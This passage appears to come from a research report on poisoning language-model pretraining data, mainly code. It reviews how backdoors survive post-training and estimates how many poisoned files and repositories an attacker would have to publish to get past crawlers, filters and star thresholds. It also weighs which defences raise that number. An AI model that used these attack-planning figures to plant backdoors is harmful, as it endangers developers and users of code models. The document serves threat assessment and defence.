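| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points | 5.3 points |
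| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |

Before post-training, the smaller and larger models shifted by similar amounts in two of the three pairs, even though the larger model's poisoning rate was ten times lower. In the third pair, the larger model shifted noticeably less. The absolute amount of poison therefore predicts the effect much better than the rate does, although dilution seems to have had some influence. As in Souly's experiments, the larger model's ability to learn from fewer examples may have offset part of the dilution.

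After post-training, the larger models kept less of the shift in preference. At 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Poisoned text without labels such as "Q" and "A" worked about as well as labelled text before post-training, but had no measurable effect on the largest model afterwards.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

If post-training removes a backdoor, it never reaches users. Continued pretraining on clean data slowly weakened Souly's German backdoor. Different ways of mixing in the poison had all produced backdoors with a success rate close to 100%, but these backdoors faded at different speeds. The team had too few cases to explain why.

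The order of the data had a larger effect in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. A poisoned file in a pretraining corpus is in a similar position, because large amounts of clean data usually follow it.

To test the effect of post-training, the team trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero in a Pythia model that had learned the backdoor from pretraining data. In GPT-3.5-Turbo, which had learned it in fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%.

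That test favoured the developer, because the new examples directly opposed the payload, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to oppose. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested realistic post-training. Hu and colleagues cite the Souly paper as evidence that poisoned behaviour survives post-training, but the paper's results suggest that it doesn't.

Hu's experiment is better evidence on this question because its post-training resembled the way developers build agents. The three stages made the agent more useful but didn't remove the backdoor. With the path trigger, the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 92.0% of the time after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The rate had been much lower before post-training, probably because the model hadn't yet learned the conversation format used in the test.

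The results could differ because post-training mainly removes behaviour that it directly opposes. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues report that Yiming Zhang's backdoor for such requests mostly disappeared. The gibberish backdoor survived, and ordinary post-training rarely teaches a model to resist a trigger for gibberish. Hu's agents were trained on many terminal commands, but probably on none that contradicted the planted claim about file paths.

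This explanation doesn't fit Graf's results, because nothing suggests that the post-training data opposed the planted preferences. Those preferences may have been easier to disturb because they were only moderate shifts in probability. The two studies also measure persistence differently. Graf and colleagues compare the effect before and after post-training, while Hu's models could barely show the backdoor until post-training had taught them the format. Hu's larger models may have done better partly because they were better at writing terminal commands of any kind.

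*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which Souly and colleagues cite, also found that backdoors, including one for inserting vulnerable code, were more likely to survive in larger models. However, Hubinger and colleagues added the backdoors by fine-tuning, not through pretraining data.

### When the aim is a worse model

An attacker may want to make a model worse in general, which is the stated aim of Slopinator. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study this kind of damage. They measure how much poison raises a model's perplexity on clean text, not whether a trigger works:

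Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of a matching clean model) − 1

In their own training runs, the damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*, where ε is the poison rate. The constants *C* and *a* changed with model size and training length.

The value of *a* determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the rate falls. Halder and colleagues prove that in a smooth model near its best solution, *a* should normally be 2, so dividing the rate by 100 divides the damage by 10,000. Their measured exponents weren't whole numbers, so they looked for a simple model that could produce such values.

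They used a form of linear regression in which a few rare examples carry much of the useful information. A number *q* describes how common extreme examples are, with lower values meaning more of them. The training procedure limits the influence of extreme examples, which restrains the poison but also discards useful information. With the best possible limit, there are two results:

- If the number of features grows in step with the number of examples, so that each feature has only a few, *a* = q / (q + 2).
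- If each feature has plenty of examples, *a* = 2 − 2/q.

When *q* is 2, these exponents are 0.5 and 1. Cutting the poison rate by a factor of 100 would reduce the damage by a factor of 10 with an exponent of 0.5 and by a factor of 100 with an exponent of 1. The exponents differ because one poisoned example can dominate a feature that has few clean examples but is diluted when there are many.

For general damage, the poisoning rate matters. If an attacker plants a fixed number of files and the corpus grows, ε falls and so does Δ. An attack like Slopinator's would therefore need more files as the corpus grew, even if a backdoor did not. The exact exponents are a less reliable guide to language models, because Halder and colleagues haven't proved the assumptions that connect the regression model to real training.

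### What this means for insecure code

None of these pretraining studies tested insecure code as a payload. Hu and colleagues call it a particularly worrying case for future research, since a coding agent would have to fit the flaw to each project instead of repeating a fixed command. The closest experiment is Schuster and colleagues' attack on GPT-2, but they didn't test whether a larger corpus would require more poisoned files.

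The clearest reason to doubt that a fixed count applies to all code backdoors is the competition from clean examples that seemed to weaken CodeBreaker. If that explanation is right, what matters is how many of the files containing the trigger are poisoned:

share of trigger examples that are poisoned = N / (N + cD)

Here *N* is the number of poisoned files, *D* is the number of clean files and *c* is the share of clean files that contain the trigger. If *c* is zero, 100% of the files containing the trigger are poisoned, however large the corpus is. Souly's tests were close to this case. The Llama datasets, for example, always contained as many refused harmful requests as poisoned ones, and the team enlarged them only with harmless instructions.

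If the trigger is common in ordinary code, the number of clean files containing it grows with the corpus, and keeping the same poisoned share requires proportionally more poisoned files. In CodeBreaker's weak certificate attack, that share was about 17% (160 poisoned files and about 760 clean ones). StarCoder2's Python code has an estimated 536,000 matching files, so the same share would require about 113,000 poisoned files.

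So α may be close to 0 for triggers that are rare in the training data and close to 1 for common ones. This hypothesis fits both the CodeBreaker results and Souly's. Hu's path trigger is worrying because it avoids the usual trade-off between common and rare triggers. A company's name can be rare in public text but common in file paths on the company's own computers.

Researchers could test this by pretraining code models of several sizes with one rare trigger and one common trigger, both paired with the same insecure payload. They would need to vary the number of poisoned files and the amount of clean code separately, repeat each run with several seeds, and measure the attack success rate again after realistic post-training.

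## Estimating how many files and repositories an attack would need

The pretraining experiments count the poisoned documents a model trains on. An attacker would have to publish more than that, because crawlers miss some files and filters remove others. If *n* is the number needed in the training data and *p* is the inclusion probability, then on average:

files to publish = n / p

Neither number is known precisely for code. The results below are orders of magnitude, useful for judging the risk and comparing defences.

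### The estimate for web comments

Graf and colleagues developed a method called HalfLife to estimate *p* for text that an attacker adds to other people's web pages. It multiplies three probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given":

p = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

They applied it to comment sections. To estimate the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with poisoned questions and answers, then ran software that extracts the main text. It kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. For the third, they put the extracted text through the filters of Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Of the pages, 28.8% passed the rules on length, symbols and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a check for English, and 47.1% of those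 passed a quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all the filters.

p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million.

Most of those attempts would fail immediately because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need about 6,300 successful posts. In a separate count, however, only 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. If the attacker could use only those, the number of pages to try would rise to about 820,000.

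The shortness of the comments is a bigger problem for the estimate. They averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents. If the amount of text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would have to try about 6 million pages.

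HalfLife can also rule out an attack, because publishing more material doesn't help if one factor is zero. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in saved web pages and found no text adverts, because browsers load adverts separately from the page.

They also had a language model revise its comments repeatedly, using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival. One likely reason is that the filters judge the whole page, and the attacker writes only a small part of it. This differs from code, where an attacker can write the entire file.

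### The same calculation for code

Anyone can put a file in their own public repository, so the first factor in HalfLife becomes 1. The remaining losses come from the five steps described at the start: collection, licence selection, deduplication, filtering and sampling.

Comparing a large crawl with the size of GitHub gives an estimate of the collection rate. GitHub's yearly activity report, *Octoverse* (2025), counts 630 million projects. A summary of the report by the Japanese technology site @IT, *「Pythonを抜いた」 いま最も使用されている言語とは GitHubの年次調査「Octoverse 2025」*, says 395 million of them were public at the end of August 2025. The Stack v3's crawl, which finished that month, covered 224 million repositories, or about 57% of the public total.

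| Step | Chance used | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected | 0.57 | Measured for an average repository | 224 million of 395 million public repositories |
| Licence accepted | 1 | Assumed | The attacker chooses the licence |
| Not a duplicate | 1 | Assumed | The attacker writes each file separately |
| Passes the filters | 0.936 | Measured on flawed code | Poison Fountain files in the StarCoder2 pipeline |
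| Sampled for training | 0.99 | Bounded between 0.988 and 1 | StarCoder2's Python files |

p = 0.57 × 1 × 1 × 0.936 × 0.99 ≈ 0.53

Some of these measurements overlap, so the calculation could easily count the same loss twice. For example, filtering and sampling together shrank StarCoder2's Python collection by 1.2% between near-deduplication and the final training set, so sampling alone removed at most 1.2%. The filter result from Zhang and colleagues already includes some near-deduplication, which is another reason to use 1 for the near-deduplication step.

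The Stack v3 offers a rough check on the result. Its training subset includes at least one file from 173 million repositories, or 44% of the public repositories on GitHub at the time. Many of the other repositories were probably empty or contained nothing usable, so the 53% estimate for a repository full of ordinary-looking code is plausible.

This is about 400 times the figure for web comments. It may still be too high, because both assumed values favour the attacker, as does the assumption that the repository stays online until the crawl. A closed laboratory's *p* could also be much lower.

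### Files and repositories

A crawler copies a whole repository or misses it entirely. Licence rules, star filters and GitHub's removals also tend to affect all of a repository's files together, while most quality filters judge each file separately. The inclusion probability therefore has two parts:

p = 0.57 for the repository × 0.93 for each file in it

If an attacker published 470 poisoned files, about 250 would survive on average, however the files were divided among repositories. With one file in each of 470 repositories, usually between about 225 and 270 would survive. With all 470 in one repository, there would be a 57% chance that about 435 survived and a 43% chance that none did.

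Even separate repositories aren't fully independent, because GitHub can delete every repository belonging to one account, and a developer who discovers a group of related accounts can exclude them all. The real spread of outcomes would therefore be wider than calculated here.

The number of repositories an attacker needs depends on how many files each one holds. The Stack v3's crawl found about 15.6 billion files with content in 224 million repositories, an average of 70 per repository. At that average, seven repositories could hold 470 files. The estimates below use one file per repository and 70 files per repository to show the range.

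### Three scenarios

The first scenario assumes that 250 poisoned files are enough, as they were for Souly's gibberish payload, and that the developer doesn't use a star filter. The attacker would need to publish about 470 files.

The second adds a 100-star minimum. At most 1% of repositories could have that many stars, so if the attacker's repositories were as likely to reach 100 stars as any others, the requirement would rise to at least 47,000 files. No number of files would be enough if none of the attacker's repositories had 100 stars, but the requirement would fall back to about 470 files if they all did, through fake stars or the hijacking of popular projects. The 47,000 figure therefore reflects how selective the filter is and doesn't predict how many files a determined attacker would need.

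The third scenario uses the poison rate from Hu and colleagues' main experiment, 0.1% of tokens. They trained on web text, so applying this rate to code is an assumption. At this rate, The Stack v3's training subset would contain 4.9 billion poisoned tokens. StarCoder2's training files averaged roughly 1,500 tokens, so the attacker would need about 3.3 million files to survive and would have to publish about 6.3 million.

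| Scenario | Files needed in training | Files to publish | Repositories with one file each | Repositories with 70 files each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 files, no star filter | 250 | 470 | 470 | 7 |
| 250 files, 100-star filter, average popularity | 250 | At least 47,000 | At least 47,000 | At least 680 |
| 0.1% of tokens, no star filter | 3.3 million | 6.3 million | 6.3 million | 90,000 |

The third answer is about 13,000 times the first, although both use the same inclusion probability. Most of the uncertainty comes from how much poison a payload needs. Pretraining models on code that contains an insecure payload would therefore narrow this range much more than measuring the filters more precisely.

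The third scenario is uncertain. Hu's 0.1% rate came to about 500,000 documents. If only the number of documents mattered, publishing about 950,000 short files would be enough. If the rate mattered and the files were as short as Hu's, at 200 tokens each, the attacker would have to publish about 46 million.

A backdoor with a common trigger could fall between the first and third scenarios. By the earlier estimate, matching the poisoned share in CodeBreaker's weak certificate attack would take about 113,000 poisoned files in StarCoder2's Python data. To get that many in, the attacker would have to publish about 210,000, and the attack might still work poorly.

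For comparison, GitHub's public repositories increased by 72 million in a year, according to @IT's summary of the 2025 *Octoverse*. This is net growth, so it isn't exactly the number of new public repositories. The summary also gives a figure of more than 121 million new repositories of all kinds. If 63% of those were public, the same share as on GitHub as a whole, about 76 million new repositories were public, which is close to the net figure.

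| Scenario | Share of yearly growth, one file per repository | Share of yearly growth, 70 files per repository |
|---|---|---|
| 250 files, no star filter | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 250 files, 100-star filter, average popularity | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 0.1% of tokens, no star filter | 1 in 11 | 1 in 800 |

In the first scenario, the attacker's repositories would be a tiny part of GitHub's growth, and far fewer than the 17,610 in the FakeGit malware network. The third scenario would take at least five times as many repositories as FakeGit, unless each held far more than 70 files. Either way, the attacker would have to publish over 9 billion tokens of code with a common purpose, which would give investigators much more to find.

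GitHub has become busier since then. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports record numbers of commits and pushes (uploads of commits). @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) adds that contributions to public repositories more than doubled to 2.5 billion in the year to September 2026. New repositories have accounted for about 55% of all commits since June, so a developer who excluded them to avoid poison would lose a lot of recent code.

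### Repeated training on the same file

A model may train on a surviving file more than once. Developers often make several passes through their data, and they sometimes upsample a part of it, which means including that part more often than the rest. If every repetition taught the model as much as a new file, the requirement would be:

files to publish = n / (p × u × e)

Here *u* is the number of times the mixture includes the file, and *e* is the number of passes. StarCoder2's largest model made about four and a half passes. With that many passes, the attacker in the first scenario would need about 105 files instead of 470. If the developer also included the attacker's files twice in the mixture, the attacker would need about 53.

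These estimates are best cases for the attacker. Repeated passes over the training data also repeat the clean code. In the CodeBreaker experiments, the smaller model produced the insecure payload less often after three passes than after one. Nobody has tested whether 56 poisoned files repeated four or five times have the same effect as 250 different ones.

If the attack depends on the poison rate, extra passes make no difference, because they repeat clean and poisoned files equally. Upsampling matters because it raises the share of whatever the developer repeats. A developer who doubled a small, supposedly high-quality part of the corpus would nearly double the rate of any poison confined to it.

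The extra stage that some developers add after pretraining has a similar effect because it gives more weight to high-quality data. Hu and colleagues didn't test such a stage, and it is unknown whether poison would persist differently there. A poisoned file selected for that stage would come later in training, with a smaller amount of clean data after it, so a count from ordinary pretraining could overstate the number of poisoned files needed.

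### Which defences raise the number most

If the other steps stay the same, a defence that removes a fraction *d* of the poison multiplies the 470 files needed in the first scenario by 1 / (1 − *d*). An attacker would need 940 files if the defence removed half of the poison, and 47,000 if it removed 99%.

| Change from the first scenario | Poison that survives the change | Files to publish |
|---|---|---|
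| Accept only permissive licences | 100% | 470 |
| Ask a language model to find poisoned files | 62–89% | 530–760 |
| Scan for vulnerabilities with CodeQL | 47–100% | 470–1,000 |
| Require stars and remove repositories flagged for fake ones | 19% | 2,500 |
| Rewrite every file and discard the originals | 6.7% | 7,100 |
| Near-deduplicate files that come in 16 similar versions | 6.25% | 7,600 |
| Remove every poisoned repository within six weeks | 6% | 7,900 |
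| Require 100 stars, with average popularity | At most 1% | At least 47,000 |
| Require 100 stars, with no starred repositories | 0% | No number is enough |

The star filter has the largest effect against an attacker who does nothing to get around it. The 19% in the table is based on the assumption that a fake-star detector would miss the same share of repositories as StarScout did in its one test.

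Near-deduplication adds almost nothing to the number of files needed if the attacker writes each file separately, and quick removal depends on somebody recognising the poison. The 6% figure for quick removal comes from the earlier illustration and is not a measured rate.

Rewriting looks more promising because the developer doesn't need to know which files are poisoned or who published them. The 6.7% figure is the share of triggers that survived when Graf and colleagues rewrote web text. If code behaved more like the harmful answers in that test, 70% would survive and the number of files needed would rise only to about 680.

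Several moderate defences can provide strong protection together if they catch different files. Rewriting that removed 93.3% of the poison, followed by a scan that removed half of the remainder, would raise the number of poisoned files an attacker needs about 30-fold, to roughly 14,000. The increase would be smaller if rewriting had already fixed the files that the scanner was best at finding.

A developer could also limit how many files each account contributes. An attacker would need the same number of files but might have to spread them across more accounts. With a limit of 70 files per account, the third scenario would take about 90,000 accounts, while the first would take only seven. Such a limit would help mainly against attacks that need a large share of the corpus. It would also discard most of the code from large, legitimate projects unless the developer made exceptions.
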